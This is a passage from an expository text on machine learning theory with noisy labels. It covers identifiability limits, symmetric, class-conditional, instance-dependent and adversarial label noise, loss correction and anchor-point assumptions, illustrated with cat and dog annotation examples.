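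A learner's rule varies with the sample, but a sample of any given size has the same distribution in both cases. Averaging the inequality over samples therefore gives the same bound for the learner's expected errors, and this bound also applies to randomized learners.

For a target and its opposite, $\Delta=1$ and the worse error is at least one half. The bound is more informative when the targets disagree on only some inputs. Suppose 10% of the pictures show a hairless animal of one particular breed. The annotators label 80% of these pictures "dog" and the rest "cat", and they label all other pictures correctly. Either the breed is a dog and they got 20% of its pictures wrong, or it is a cat and they got 80% wrong. The overall noise rate is then 2% or 8%, both low by the standards of paid annotation. But $\Delta=0.1$, so every learner has an expected error of at least 5% in one of the two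 cases.

A learner that knew where the targets disagree could achieve this bound by tossing a coin for each hairless animal and classifying everything else correctly. Its error would be 5% whichever target was true. ERM would instead predict the majority label for hairless animals, "dog", and its error would be either zero or 10%.

With more classes the bound is higher, because more answers can be wrong. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove a version for $K$ classes. They consider problems in which the noisy labels carry no usable signal about the right answer on up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs. For any learner, some such problem gives an expected error that exceeds the Bayes classifier's by at least

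$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\varepsilon+\text{a term of order }\frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt n},$$

where $n$ is the sample size and $\kappa$ measures how much of the clean signal survives in the labels on the other inputs. With two classes, the part that does not depend on $n$ is $\varepsilon/2$. With ten classes it is $0.9\,\varepsilon$, because a blind guess among ten answers is wrong nine times in ten.

### Larger samples and larger admissible sets

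The bound of half the disagreement does not weaken as the sample covers more of the inputs, unlike the bound in the worst-case no-free-lunch theorem. If the company collected a million labels for every picture, it would know precisely that annotators label 70% of the pointed-eared animals "cat", but that figure is compatible with both targets. In Zhu and colleagues' formula, a larger $n$ shrinks only the second term.

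Allowing more kinds of noise never makes the problem easier. The worst-case error is at least half the largest disagreement between any two admissible targets that fit the same observed distribution. Adding a noise process keeps all the existing pairs and may create new ones, so this lower bound stays the same or rises.

The error floor can rise abruptly when the range of possible noise rates widens. Suppose every picture has one correct label, any target is possible, and annotators flip labels at a single unknown rate. If the company knows that this rate is at most 45%, the more common label for each picture is correct, and the floor is zero. If the rate may be as high as 60%, a target with 40% of its labels flipped looks exactly like its opposite with 60% flipped, and the floor is one half.

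Two answers remain open when the admissible set contains both $\eta$ and $1-\eta$. A high noise rate alone doesn't cause this. If the company knows that exactly 70% of the labels are wrong, it can reverse the majority label for each picture. It can also recover the correct labels if it knows the rate is either 10% or 70%. The labels for each picture split nine to one in the first case and seven to three in the second, so the company can tell the rate from the split. If 30% is also possible, a seven-to-three split is ambiguous because it fits both 30% and 70%.

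A limit on the overall noise rate is not enough if the noise may depend on the picture. Suppose the company knows only that at most 8% of its labels are wrong. One breed might make up 16% of the pictures, and the annotators might label that breed by tossing a coin and label the rest correctly. They get half of that breed's pictures wrong whether it is a cat or a dog, so 8% of all labels are wrong in both cases. Here $\Delta=0.16$ and the floor is 8%, the same as the permitted noise rate. An adversary trying to do as much harm as possible can use the same construction.

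This applies fully to noise-agnostic learners. If a guarantee for such a method must hold under every noise process, the opposite target is always possible, so with two classes the guarantee can be no better than random guessing.

### When the pictures themselves are ambiguous

So far every picture has had one correct label. If pictures are ambiguous even before the noise, more explanations fit the same labels, but choosing the wrong one adds less error.

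Toner gives an example in what he calls a sketch of a no-free-lunch theorem for label noise. He says outright that the argument is "not rigorous" and does not state it as a formal theorem. He starts from the same observation, that a learner's output depends on the clean distribution and the noise only through the observed distribution they produce together. He then applies two noise processes in succession, one that flips 60% of labels and one that flips 10%:

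$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.6\\0.6&0.4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.42&0.58\\0.58&0.42\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose a picture certainly shows a cat. After the 60% flips, its label is "cat" with probability 0.4 and "dog" with probability 0.6. After the 10% flips as well, the probabilities are 0.42 and 0.58. The learner sees only these final probabilities, which have at least two explanations. One is that pictures of this kind always show cats, and annotators mislabel 58% of them. Another is that 40% of these pictures show cats and 60% show dogs, and annotators mislabel 10% of them. The best answer is "cat" under the first explanation and "dog" under the second, so a learner that does well under one does badly under the other. Toner adds that infinitely many other combinations of a true distribution and a noise process produce the same observed distribution.

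The bound of half the disagreement needs a small change to cover this case. Suppose the wrong answer raises the error on such pictures by $m_1$ under one explanation and by $m_2$ under the other, compared with the best answer. If the learner gives the answer that is best under the first explanation with probability $s$, its extra error is $(1-s)m_1$ under that explanation and $s\,m_2$ under the other. These are equal at $s=m_1/(m_1+m_2)$, and moving $s$ in either direction makes one of them larger, so the worse of the two is never below

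$$\frac{m_1m_2}{m_1+m_2}.$$

If each mistake adds 1 to the error rate, this is one half, as before. In Toner's example, answering "dog" when the picture certainly shows a cat adds 1, while answering "cat" when 60% of such pictures show dogs adds only $0.6-0.4=0.2$. The floor on the extra error for these pictures is $0.2/1.2$, or about 17 percentage points. This fills in the part that the sketch leaves informal, at least for two classes.

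Toner avoids this ambiguity by allowing only noise that preserves the most probable label at every input, which he calls class-preserving noise. The observed distribution does not require this assumption. A rule that always reversed the majority label would be just as consistent if one allowed only noise that reverses it.

One might suppose that annotators must be wrong more often than right, at least on some pictures, for such confusion to arise. They need not be. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, construct two clean distributions that become identical under quite moderate noise. With one choice of their parameter, 62.5% of a certain kind of picture show cats, and annotators mislabel a fifth of the cats and none of the dogs. Alternatively, 37.5% show cats, and annotators mislabel a fifth of the dogs and none of the cats. Both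 produce "cat" labels exactly half the time:

$$0.625\times0.8=0.5,\qquad 0.375+0.625\times0.2=0.5 .$$

The annotators are right at least four times in five about each animal, but the best answer is still not identifiable.

Im and Grigas use this construction to prove a lower bound on excess error that holds for every sample size. If the two flip probabilities at each input add up to at most $\rho<1$, then any learner's expected error can exceed the Bayes classifier's by at least $\rho/16$. In the example, $\rho=0.4$, which gives 2.5 percentage points. The theorem holds even when there are *anchor points*, inputs that certainly belong to one class, which many methods use to estimate flip rates. Anchor points help when the flip rates are the same for all pictures of a class. If the rates vary from picture to picture, we can't infer how often annotators mislabel a blurred cat from how often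 they mislabel an unmistakable one.

### When the noise ignores the picture

It is natural to ask whether the truth becomes identifiable once the flip probabilities depend only on the class. Bakshi and Maity (2023), in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates*, show that usually it does not. They make three assumptions in the learner's favour:

- The flip probabilities depend on the true class and not on the input.
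- The learner knows what proportion of inputs belongs to each class.
- The table of flip probabilities has a positive determinant. With two classes, this means that the two flip rates add up to less than 1, which excludes the case of 70% flips in both directions.

The learner does not know the flip rates themselves. Under these conditions, Bakshi and Maity prove that the observed distribution determines the Bayes classifier only if there are exactly two classes and they are equally common.

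For two classes the reason is a cut-off that moves. Let $\pi$ be the known share of cats, $\alpha$ the rate at which annotators call cats "dog", and $\beta$ the rate at which they call dogs "cat". If a fraction $r$ of some kind of picture shows cats, annotators write "cat" under a fraction $q=r(1-\alpha)+(1-r)\beta$ of them. The best answer is "cat" when $r$ is at least one half, which is the same as

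$$q\;\geq\;\frac{1-\alpha+\beta}{2}.$$

The learner also knows the overall share of "cat" labels, $p'=\pi(1-\alpha)+(1-\pi)\beta$. Using this to eliminate $\alpha$ gives the cut-off

$$\frac{p'+(2\pi-1)\beta}{2\pi}.$$

When $\pi=\frac12$, the cut-off is $p'$, which does not depend on the unknown $\beta$. A learner then answers "cat" wherever annotators write "cat" more often than they do on average. For any other $\pi$, the cut-off depends on $\beta$.

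Suppose that 75% of all pictures show cats and that 60% of all labels are "cat". Annotators might mislabel 20% of the cats and none of the dogs, which puts the cut-off at 40%, or they might mislabel 30% of each, which puts it at 50%. The table gives an observed distribution that fits both cases.

| Kind of picture | Share of all pictures | Labelled "cat" | True share of cats if 20% of cats and no dogs are mislabelled | True share of cats if 30% of both are mislabelled |
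|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed ears | 67.5% | 70% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Blurred | 20% | 45% | 56.25% | 37.5% |
| Long snout | 12.5% | 30% | 37.5% | 0% |

The two explanations give the same answer for pictures with pointed ears and for those with long snouts, but different answers for blurred pictures. The wrong answer adds 12.5 points to the error on blurred pictures if one explanation is true and 25 if the other is, so by the formula above no learner can keep the extra error on them below 8.3 points in both cases. Over all pictures, that is only 1.7 points. The extra error could be much larger only if many pictures were close to the cut-off, and the theorem does not determine how common such pictures are. If the company also knows that every picture has one correct label, this ambiguity disappears when there are only two classes. The pictures then fall into two groups, and since the flip rates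 add up to less than 1, annotators write "cat" more often in the group that shows cats.

With three or more classes, even that knowledge is not enough. Suppose cats, dogs and foxes are equally common and every label is correct. In a second world, annotators call every cat a dog, every dog a fox and every fox a cat, and the true classes are shifted so that the observed labels stay the same. Both worlds have a determinant of 1, equally common classes and the same observed distribution. Shifting the names once more gives a third such world. Any answer for a given animal is right in exactly one of the three, so the worst-case error is at least two thirds. Bakshi and Maity use such a permutation in their proof for equally common classes.

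They also propose a method for the one favourable case, a version of ERM that gives mistakes on the rarer label more weight. In a simulation with two equally common classes, it did as well as a classifier trained on clean labels once there were 2,500 training examples. When one class made up 35% of the data, a gap remained even with large samples. They warn that a learner cannot tell from the noisy labels alone whether the classes are equally common, so even the favourable case depends on outside knowledge of the class proportions.

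### Prior beliefs about the noise

A Bayesian might hope to avoid these worst cases by assigning probabilities to the possible truths and noise processes and letting the data revise them. But if two explanations $W_1$ and $W_2$ give every sample $\tilde S$ the same probability, Bayes' rule reduces to

$$\frac{\Pr(W_1\mid\tilde S)}{\Pr(W_2\mid\tilde S)}=\frac{\Pr(W_1)}{\Pr(W_2)} .$$

Someone who starts out believing that careless annotators are 999 times as likely as perverse ones will still believe this after seeing any number of labels. The data do settle many other questions, such as whether the observed split is seven to three or nine to one.

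Magdon-Ismail's theorem shows that the data provide no information about the noise when the prior gives all targets equal weight and the noise is additive, meaning that it adds a random amount to the correct value.

The earlier calculation with two labels extends to additive noise, as a clock face shows. Suppose each correct value is one of twelve hours, all equally likely and independent of each other, and the noise moves the hand forward by a random number of hours. The learner sees one reading for each input. The probability of any particular reading $r$ is

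$$\sum_{k=1}^{12}\frac1{12}\Pr(\text{noise}=r-k)=\frac1{12},$$

because the sum runs over all twelve possible shifts and their probabilities add up to 1. This is so whether the noise leaves every hand alone, moves every hand three hours or spins them all at random.

The condition on the prior makes the theorem less worrying than it sounds. Critics of the averaged no-free-lunch theorem objected mainly to its equal weighting of all targets, and Barnard (2011), in *Determination and the no-free-lunch paradox*, argues that this prior has other unpalatable consequences. If similar inputs instead usually have similar correct values, a learner that sees widely scattered readings for similar inputs can infer that the noise is large. Estimating the noise accurately may still be hard. Magdon-Ismail (1998), in *Supervised learning in probabilistic environments*, found that maximum likelihood estimates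 of changing noise in time series were systematically biased towards low values.

A preference for smooth targets does not remove all of this uncertainty. If the noise sets every clock exactly three hours fast, the readings and the true times both form perfectly smooth patterns, so the preference gives no reason to believe that the clocks are right rather than three hours fast. Similarly, a preference for simple rules cannot show whether annotators have swapped "cat" and "dog".

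### Isn't such noise rare?

The argument may seem to have little practical importance. Nobody expects annotators to be wrong seven times in ten, let alone to rename every animal according to a fixed scheme, and a company that ignores these possibilities will almost always be right.

It is reasonable to assume that such noise is rare, but this is the kind of assumption that a learner needs, according to the argument. It rules out some noise processes, or gives them little weight, for reasons that do not come from the noisy labels. Those reasons are good for pet photographs, since people recognise cats and have no motive to lie. They are weaker for rare diseases, or when the labels come from people who gain by misleading the learner.

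The risk also depends on whether the rare thing is a group of annotators or a kind of picture. If one group of annotators in a thousand swaps all its labels, a company that hires a random group has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a useless program. That may be acceptable, but it describes the average group and is not a guarantee for every noise process in the set. If instead every group is wrong about some breed that appears in 4% of pictures, the company gets a program that is wrong about that breed whichever group it hires. Toner gives the example that annotators might call most wolves dogs. Wei and colleagues found some pictures to which all three workers gave the same wrong label.

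Published experiments offer weak evidence about how common such noise is. Toner reviewed 211 experiments from 11 papers on training with noisy labels and found that the noise changed the most probable label in only three experiments, all from one paper. But in most of the 211, the researchers had added the noise themselves, so the count mainly reflects which kinds of noise they chose to study.

Zhu and colleagues have better evidence because they studied mistakes people actually made. They trained one simple classifier on the clean CIFAR-10 labels and another on the deliberately bad set, about 40% of which is wrong, and compared their estimated class probabilities. They conjecture that the most probable noisy label differs from the most probable clean label on at most 4% of pictures. If so, most of the errors do no harm once there is enough data. A learner that ignores the noise can then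 come within about four percentage points of the Bayes classifier, provided the class of rules it chooses from contains the best one for the noisy labels.

This supports the objection for one collection of small, familiar pictures. But Zhu and colleagues needed the clean labels to obtain the estimate. A company that has only its annotators' labels cannot repeat the comparison, and its data could look exactly the same if its own figure were 30% instead of 4%.

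## Label noise: the assumptions that make the clean answer recoverable

A company that has only its annotators' labels must assume something about how the annotators make mistakes. The simplest assumption is that they mislabel every picture with the same probability. Weaker assumptions let that probability depend on the animal shown or on the particular picture, or leave part of the choice to an adversary. As the assumptions weaken, the learner recovers less or has to know more about the pictures.

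### One flip rate for all pictures

Dana Angluin and Philip Laird brought symmetric noise into PAC learning in 1988. With two classes, a biased coin decides separately for each example whether to flip its label, and $\eta$ is the probability of a flip. A rule $h$ then conflicts with an observed label in two cases. Either the label is correct and the rule is wrong, which has probability $(1-\eta)\,\mathrm{err}(h)$, or the coin flipped the label and the rule is right, which has probability $\eta\,(1-\mathrm{err}(h))$. Adding the two gives the disagreement rate:

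$$\mathrm{dis}(h)=\eta+(1-2\eta)\,\mathrm{err}(h).$$

For $\eta=0.3$ this is $0.3+0.4\,\mathrm{err}(h)$.

| Rule | Error on clean labels | Disagreement with observed labels |
|---|---|---|
| The target | 0% | 30% |
| A good rule | 5% | 32% |
| A mediocre rule | 20% | 38% |
| A coin toss | 50% | 50% |
| The opposite of the target | 100% | 70% |

When $\eta$ is below one half, the noise doesn't change how the rules rank by error, so the rule with the fewest expected conflicts with the noisy labels is also the best rule on clean data, and ERM needs no correction. This holds even if the class doesn't contain the target. If $\eta$ exceeds one half, $1-2\eta$ is negative and the ranking reverses.

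Noise does shrink the gaps between rules. The good rule is 5 points worse than the target on clean labels but only 2 points worse on the observed ones, because every gap shrinks to 0.4 of its size. To choose correctly between two rules, the learner must measure their disagreement rates to within half the gap, and the measurement error falls only with the square root of the sample size. Gaps of 0.4 times the size therefore require $1/0.4^2=6.25$ times as many examples. For a finite class that contains the target, Diochnos proves that ERM achieves an error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

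$$m\;\geq\;\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta_b)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta},$$

where $\eta_b$ is an upper bound on the flip rate.

For the 3.5 billion cat rules, with an error below 5% and 99% confidence, the formula gives about 22,000 photographs if $\eta_b=0$ and 136,000 if $\eta_b=0.3$. Even the first figure is much larger than the 532 that were enough for clean labels, because the earlier proof could discard a rule at its first mistake. When some labels may be wrong, a conflict with one label no longer shows that the rule is wrong. Laird later found a better bound that grows with $1/\varepsilon$ rather than $1/\varepsilon^2$.

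ERM does not use the flip rate, but the user needs the upper bound $\eta_b$ to know when the sample is large enough, because no single sample size is enough for every rate below one half. The formula gives 2.2 million photographs for $\eta_b=0.45$ and 55 million for $\eta_b=0.49$.

If the class contains the target, the learner can estimate such a bound from the noisy data. The target disagrees with a fraction $\eta$ of the labels and no rule disagrees with fewer, so on a large sample the lowest disagreement rate is close to $\eta$. Angluin and Laird's procedure tries 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on as the bound, halving the gap to 1/2 each time. For each candidate bound, it draws a fresh sample large enough to measure every rule's disagreement rate to within half of the current gap. It stops when some rule's measured rate is below the candidate bound by more than this margin of error.

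Suppose $\eta=0.3$. The guess of 25% fails because it would require a rule with a measured disagreement rate below 12.5%. The procedure then accepts either 37.5% or 43.75%. For the cat rules, it uses a total of fewer than 20,000 photographs, with 99% confidence. If the class lacks the target, the lowest disagreement rate is higher than $\eta$, so an accepted bound is still valid but may be higher than necessary. But the procedure cannot establish that most labels are correct, because it accepts the same bounds if annotators get 70% of the labels wrong and the class contains the target's opposite.

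Symmetric noise can also make ERM much harder to compute. For example, suppose each rule calls an animal a cat if it has every feature on some list. With clean labels, a learner can start with all the features and cross out each one that some cat lacks. With noisy labels, a single dog labelled "cat" could make the learner cross out a feature that belongs on the correct list. ERM then has to find the list that disagrees with the fewest labels. Angluin and Laird proved that this is NP-hard, so probably no fast algorithm does it for every sample.

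However, Diochnos points out that one can learn these rules efficiently without ERM, by using statistics for each feature. If the target requires pointed ears, every picture that lacks them shows a dog, and the share of these pictures labelled "cat" is $\eta$. If some of these pictures show cats, the share is higher and the learner can drop the feature from its rule.

### Flip rates that depend on the animal

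Under class-conditional noise, annotators label a fraction $\alpha$ of cats "dog" and a fraction $\beta$ of dogs "cat". ERM can then fail, as it did in the opening section, where careless annotators with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.6$ caused it to rank "always cat" above the target. A learner given the two rates can fix this with *loss correction*. The *loss* is the number that scores an answer against a label, ordinarily 0 for a match and 1 for a conflict. Loss correction replaces it with a loss whose average over the annotators' labels equals the ordinary loss on the true label.

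Suppose a rule answers "cat", and let $a$ and $b$ be its corrected losses when the label is "cat" and "dog". The average must be 0 if the picture shows a cat and 1 if it shows a dog:

$$0.9a+0.1b=0,\qquad 0.6a+0.4b=1 .$$

The solution is $a=-\frac13$ and $b=3$. The same calculation for the answer "dog" completes the table.

| | Label says "cat" | Label says "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Rule answers "cat" | −1/3 | 3 |
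| Rule answers "dog" | 4/3 | −2 |

Annotators write "cat" under 75% of the pictures, so "always cat" has an average corrected loss of $0.75\times(-\frac13)+0.25\times3=0.5$, which is its clean error. The target's average is $0.9\times(-\frac13)+0.1\times3=0$ on cats and $0.6\times\frac43-0.4\times2=0$ on dogs. The corrected loss therefore ranks the two rules correctly. It does so even though $\beta$ exceeds one half, because the usual condition is only that $\alpha+\beta<1$.

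The correction makes the measurements less precise. The losses range from −2 to 3 instead of 0 to 1, so Hoeffding's inequality requires 25 times as many examples for the same precision. As $\alpha+\beta$ approaches 1, the corrected losses grow without limit.

Toner calls this method *backward* correction, because it undoes the noise in the labels. *Forward* correction, which is common with neural networks, adds the noise to the predictions. If a model is certain that a picture shows a dog, the flip rates convert its prediction to a 60% chance of the label "cat" and a 40% chance of the label "dog", and training compares these probabilities with the noisy labels. Both methods need the table of flip probabilities, which is hard to estimate when there are many classes. With 100 classes, the table has 9,900 free entries.

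### Estimating unknown flip rates

The previous section showed that, in general, the observed distribution does not determine the flip rates even if they depend only on the class. An assumption about the pictures can fill the gap. If a fraction $r$ of some kind of picture shows cats, annotators write "cat" under a fraction

$$q=\beta+(1-\alpha-\beta)\,r$$

of them. Provided that $\alpha+\beta<1$, this fraction rises with $r$, from $\beta$ when no picture of that kind shows a cat to $1-\alpha$ when all of them do. So if both classes have anchor points, the lowest observed share of "cat" labels is $\beta$ and the highest is $1-\alpha$. The learner does not need to be told which pictures are the anchor points, because they are the ones with the most extreme shares.

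In the earlier example with two explanations, the share of "cat" labels ranged from 30% for long snouts to 70% for pointed ears. If both classes have anchor points, then $1-\alpha=0.7$ and $\beta=0.3$, so annotators mislabelled 30% of the cats and 30% of the dogs. Under the other explanation, in which they mislabelled 20% of the cats and no dogs, every kind of picture includes both cats and dogs, so neither class has anchor points.

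Anchor points are a stronger assumption than necessary. Scott, Blanchard and Handy (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, replaced them with *mutual irreducibility*. Let $P_{\text{cat}}$ and $P_{\text{dog}}$ be the distributions of cat pictures and dog pictures. They are mutually irreducible if neither is a mixture that contains some of the other. That is, there is no distribution $Q$ and no $\gamma>0$ for which

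$$P_{\text{cat}}=(1-\gamma)\,Q+\gamma\,P_{\text{dog}},$$

and the same holds with the classes exchanged.

Guessing a person's sex from height shows how the two assumptions differ. Suppose the heights of men and women follow bell curves with different averages and the same spread. Both sexes occur at every height, so there are no anchor points. But the share of men approaches 100% among very tall people and 0% among very short ones, which is enough for mutual irreducibility. If one curve is wider, mutual irreducibility fails, because the group with the wider curve stays above some positive percentage of people at every height.

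Scott, Blanchard and Handy proved that if the noise is not too heavy and the classes are mutually irreducible, the observed distribution determines both clean class distributions. They also showed that every label noise problem has exactly one explanation that meets these conditions, and that it is the one with the most noise. The assumption therefore can't be refuted using the labels. If the annotators in the example really mislabelled 20% of the cats and no dogs, a learner relying on mutual irreducibility would still infer that they mislabelled 30% of each, and would classify the blurred animals as dogs, although 56% of them are cats.

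Even when the assumption holds, learning can be slow, because estimating $\alpha$ requires pictures that almost certainly show cats, and these may be rare. Measuring a flip rate of about 30% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,100 such pictures. If only one photograph in 10,000 is clear enough, the company must collect 21 million. Reeve and Kabán (2019), in *Classification with Unknown Class-Conditional Label Noise on Non-Compact Feature Spaces*, determined the best possible learning rates in such a setting. The error falls about as quickly with sample size as it does for clean labels if the class probabilities approach 0 and 1 fast enough, but necessarily falls more slowly if they approach more gradually.

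### Flip rates that depend on the picture

People are more likely to mislabel a blurred photograph than a sharp one. *Massart noise*, named after the mathematician Pascal Massart, allows each input $x$ its own flip rate $\eta(x)$, subject to

$$\eta(x)\;\leq\;\eta_b\;<\;\tfrac12\qquad\text{for every }x .$$

The learner does not know the function $\eta(x)$. The noise rate for a given picture must be the same whether the picture shows a cat or a dog. This requirement matters only if the picture could show either.

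Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved that such noise leaves the Bayes classifier unchanged. If $r(x)$ is the true probability of a cat and $q(x)$ the probability of the label "cat", then

$$q(x)-\tfrac12=(1-2\eta(x))\,\big(r(x)-\tfrac12\big).$$

The factor $1-2\eta(x)$ is positive, so $q(x)$ is above one half exactly when $r(x)$ is. This holds even if the noise varies from picture to picture in any way and the pictures are ambiguous.

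The same equation limits the cost of errors. A wrong answer at $x$ adds $|2r(x)-1|$ to the error on clean labels and $1-2\eta(x)$ times as much to the error on observed labels. Averaging over pictures gives

$$\text{excess error on clean labels}\;\leq\;\frac{\text{excess error on observed labels}}{1-2\eta_b},$$

where excess error is the difference from the Bayes classifier's error. If no flip rate exceeds 30%, a rule within 2 points of the best possible error on the observed labels is within 5 points on the clean ones. Any method that approaches the best possible error on noisy data therefore does so on clean data as well, although finding a good rule can take far more computing time under Massart noise.

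A weaker condition, named after Alexandre Tsybakov, allows flip rates arbitrarily close to one half if they are rare enough. For instance, it might require that at most 1% of pictures have a rate above 49% and at most 0.1% have a rate above 49.9%.

But the result applies only to decisions with a cut-off at one half. Suppose a hospital wants to follow up every scan with more than a 20% chance of showing a disease, because missing a case is worse than raising a false alarm. Menon and colleagues show that for a cut-off $t$ on the true probability, the matching cut-off on the observed labels is

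$$t+\eta(x)\,(1-2t).$$

For the hospital, this is 20% for a scan that nobody mislabels and 38% for a scan with a flip rate of 30%. If 30% of the labels for some kind of scan are "disease", the true chance of disease is 30% if nobody mislabels those scans and zero if the flip rate is 30%. The hospital would need to know $\eta(x)$ for each kind of scan.

The result also requires the class of rules to include the Bayes classifier. Suppose the class contains only two rules. The first is wrong only about one breed, which makes up 10% of the pictures, and the second is wrong only about another, which makes up 20%. Annotators flip 30% of the labels for the second breed and get everything else right. The first rule then conflicts with $10\%+0.3\times20\%=16\%$ of the labels and the second with $0.7\times20\%=14\%$, so ERM chooses the second, which is the worse rule. A theorem of Ghosh, Manwani and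 Sastry, which Menon and colleagues quote, bounds the clean error of the chosen rule by the best clean error in the class divided by $1-2\eta_b$, which here is $10\%/0.4=25\%$. The bound is tight, since ERM would still choose the second rule if the breed it gets wrong made up just under 25% of the pictures.

### Ranking when the cut-off is unknown

When the flip rates depend on both the picture and the true class, the Bayes classifier for the noisy labels can differ from the one for the clean labels, as in Im and Grigas's example. A learner may still be able to *rank* the pictures from least to most likely to show a cat. The standard measure of a ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random cat picture ranks above a random dog picture.

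For class-conditional noise the ranking survives because $q$ rises with $r$. The learner knows that pictures with more "cat" labels are more likely to show cats, though not how many labels are enough to make "cat" the better answer. Menon and colleagues extend this to noise that also depends on the picture, under three conditions:

- The two flip rates for any picture add up to less than 1.
- Both rates depend on the picture only through a score that orders pictures by their true probability of showing a cat, and neither rate falls as that probability gets closer to one half.
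- The rate for cats minus the rate for dogs never rises as the score rises.

The second condition fits annotators who find ambiguous pictures harder to label. The third prevents the noise from changing the order of the pictures. Without it, annotators might mislabel the clearer cats so often that those pictures received fewer "cat" labels than more doubtful ones.

When the score is a weighted sum of the features, Menon and colleagues recommend an existing algorithm, the Isotron. It alternates between adjusting the weights and fitting a rising curve from scores to label probabilities, and it does not require the flip rates. They tested it on handwritten sixes and sevens, flipping labels more often for digits near the boundary. With 45% of the labels flipped, the Isotron classified 81% of new digits correctly, compared with 69% for ridge regression, a standard linear method. With 16% flipped,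 both methods classified about 99% correctly.

This is a favourable test. They generated the noise to match their assumptions and removed the digits closest to the boundary beforehand.

### An adversary who may only act at random moments

Suppose a coin selects each example with probability $\eta<\frac12$, and an adversary decides whether to flip the selected labels. The adversary may consider everything that has happened so far. Diochnos calls this malicious classification noise. It includes Massart noise, since an adversary with $\eta=\eta_b$ can flip each selected label with probability $\eta(x)/\eta_b$.

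If the class contains the target, ERM needs no more examples against this adversary than the formula for symmetric noise requires, although one would expect its noise to be harder than random flips. The proof, which Diochnos credits to Robert Sloan, starts by flipping every selected label in the sample. This is ordinary symmetric noise, so with high probability the target has fewer conflicts than any rule with error $\varepsilon$ or more. The adversary can then only restore some of the labels.

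Restoring a flipped label removes one conflict for the target, which is right about every picture. For a bad rule, it removes one conflict if the rule is right about that picture and adds one if it is wrong. The target's lead over the bad rule therefore stays the same or grows by two, so the adversary can't hurt the learner by flipping fewer labels.

This argument fails if the class does not contain the target, because restoring a label can then hurt the best available rule. In the example with two breeds, an adversary with $\eta=0.3$ makes ERM choose the worse rule by flipping selected labels only for the second breed. The argument also requires random selection, because an adversary who could choose the positions could use all his flips on one breed and mislabel most of its pictures.

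### Noise that preserves the most probable label

With more than two classes, a label can be wrong more than half the time and still be useful. Symmetric noise at rate $\eta$ with $c$ classes replaces the true label by each of the others with probability $\eta/(c-1)$. If an input belongs to class $i$ with probability $p_i$, its observed label is $i$ with probability

$$\tilde p_i=\frac{\eta}{c-1}+\Big(1-\frac{c\,\eta}{c-1}\Big)p_i .$$

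This rises with $p_i$ as long as $\eta<(c-1)/c$, so the most probable class remains the most probable after the noise is added. With ten classes, the noise rate must be below 90%. At a noise rate of 89%, a picture that certainly shows a cat gets the label "cat" 11% of the time and each of the other nine labels 9.9% of the time. With enough data the learner can still find the right answer, but the gaps between class probabilities shrink to 1/90 of their size, so measuring them with the same relative precision takes about 8,100 times as many examples.

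Symmetric noise is thus class-preserving whatever the true class probabilities are. Toner proves that a noise process preserves the most probable class for every distribution of inputs and labels if and only if it is symmetric at each input, with a rate below $(c-1)/c$. The rate may vary between inputs, so with two classes the condition allows exactly the flip rates $\eta(x)<\frac12$ that Menon and colleagues studied.

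For two classes, it is easy to see why nothing else works. Suppose a kind of picture shows cats exactly half the time. If slightly more than half showed cats, "cat" would have to be the more common label, and if slightly fewer did, "dog" would. At exactly one half the labels must therefore split evenly, so

$$\tfrac12(1-\alpha)+\tfrac12\beta=\tfrac12,$$

which holds only if $\alpha=\beta$. With more classes, unequal flips can likewise tip a close contest between the two most probable classes.

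Suppose annotators label 30% of cats "dog" and make no mistakes about dogs:

| Kind of picture | True probabilities (cat, dog) | Label probabilities ("cat", "dog") |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.42, 0.58) |
| Sharp | (1, 0) | (0.7, 0.3) |

The annotators make the same kind of mistake in both rows, but it changes the best answer only for the blurred pictures. This noise reverses the top label when the true probability of a cat is between 50% and 71%. If the company knows that none of its pictures fall in that range, it can ignore the noise and fit the labels, provided it has enough data and a rich enough class.

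An assumption about the data can therefore replace one about the noise. If the pictures may be ambiguous to any degree, only symmetric noise is safe to ignore. If every picture has one correct label, Toner shows that class-conditional noise is also safe to ignore, as long as annotators give each class its correct label more often than any other single label. With two classes, the flip rates can differ if both are below one half, such as 40% for cats and 10% for dogs. Im and Grigas's counterexample no longer applies, because it depended on pictures that could show either animal.

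Between these extremes, the clearer the pictures are, the more noise the learner can tolerate. Suppose annotators label some cats "dog", some dogs "fox" and some foxes "cat", all at the same rate $\eta<\frac12$. Toner proves that the top class survives if it is at least

$$\frac{1-\eta}{1-2\eta}$$

times as probable as the runner-up. This ratio is 1.75 for a rate of 30% and 5.5 for a rate of 45%.

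Some evidence suggests that standard image datasets are clear enough. No classifier's expected accuracy can exceed the average probability of the most probable class. Toner cites a classifier with 99.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images and infers that this average is at least 0.995. If so, the most probable class has a probability below 71% for at most about 1.8% of the images. Relabelling 30% of one class as another would therefore change the best answer for at most about 1.8% of them. Toner cautions that researchers have reused the same test images for years, which may have inflated the accuracy figures.

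The company cannot tell from the noisy labels whether its pictures are ambiguous or its annotators made mistakes. But it can look at the pictures and see how many are blurred, which is easier than finding out how a group of annotators makes mistakes. Even clear pictures don't prevent errors if the annotators consistently mistake one breed of cat for a dog.

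## Adversarial corruption: limiting how much is corrupted, not how

The assumptions in the previous section describe how annotators make mistakes, but sometimes a company has a better idea of how much of its data is corrupted than of how. It may have bought photographs from many suppliers and believe that at most one in ten is dishonest, but not know what a dishonest supplier would do. The theory of adversarial noise limits only the share of corrupted examples and lets an adversary decide everything else, including the pictures. A learner's classification error can still be bounded, but it no longer approaches zero as the sample grows.

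### Malicious and nasty noise

Leslie Valiant introduced *malicious noise* in 1985, one year after the PAC model. At noise rate $\eta$, the sample grows one example at a time:

1. A coin lands heads with probability $\eta$.
2. On tails, the learner receives a random picture from $D$ with its correct label.
3. On heads, the adversary supplies any picture with any label, and may take into account everything that has happened so far.

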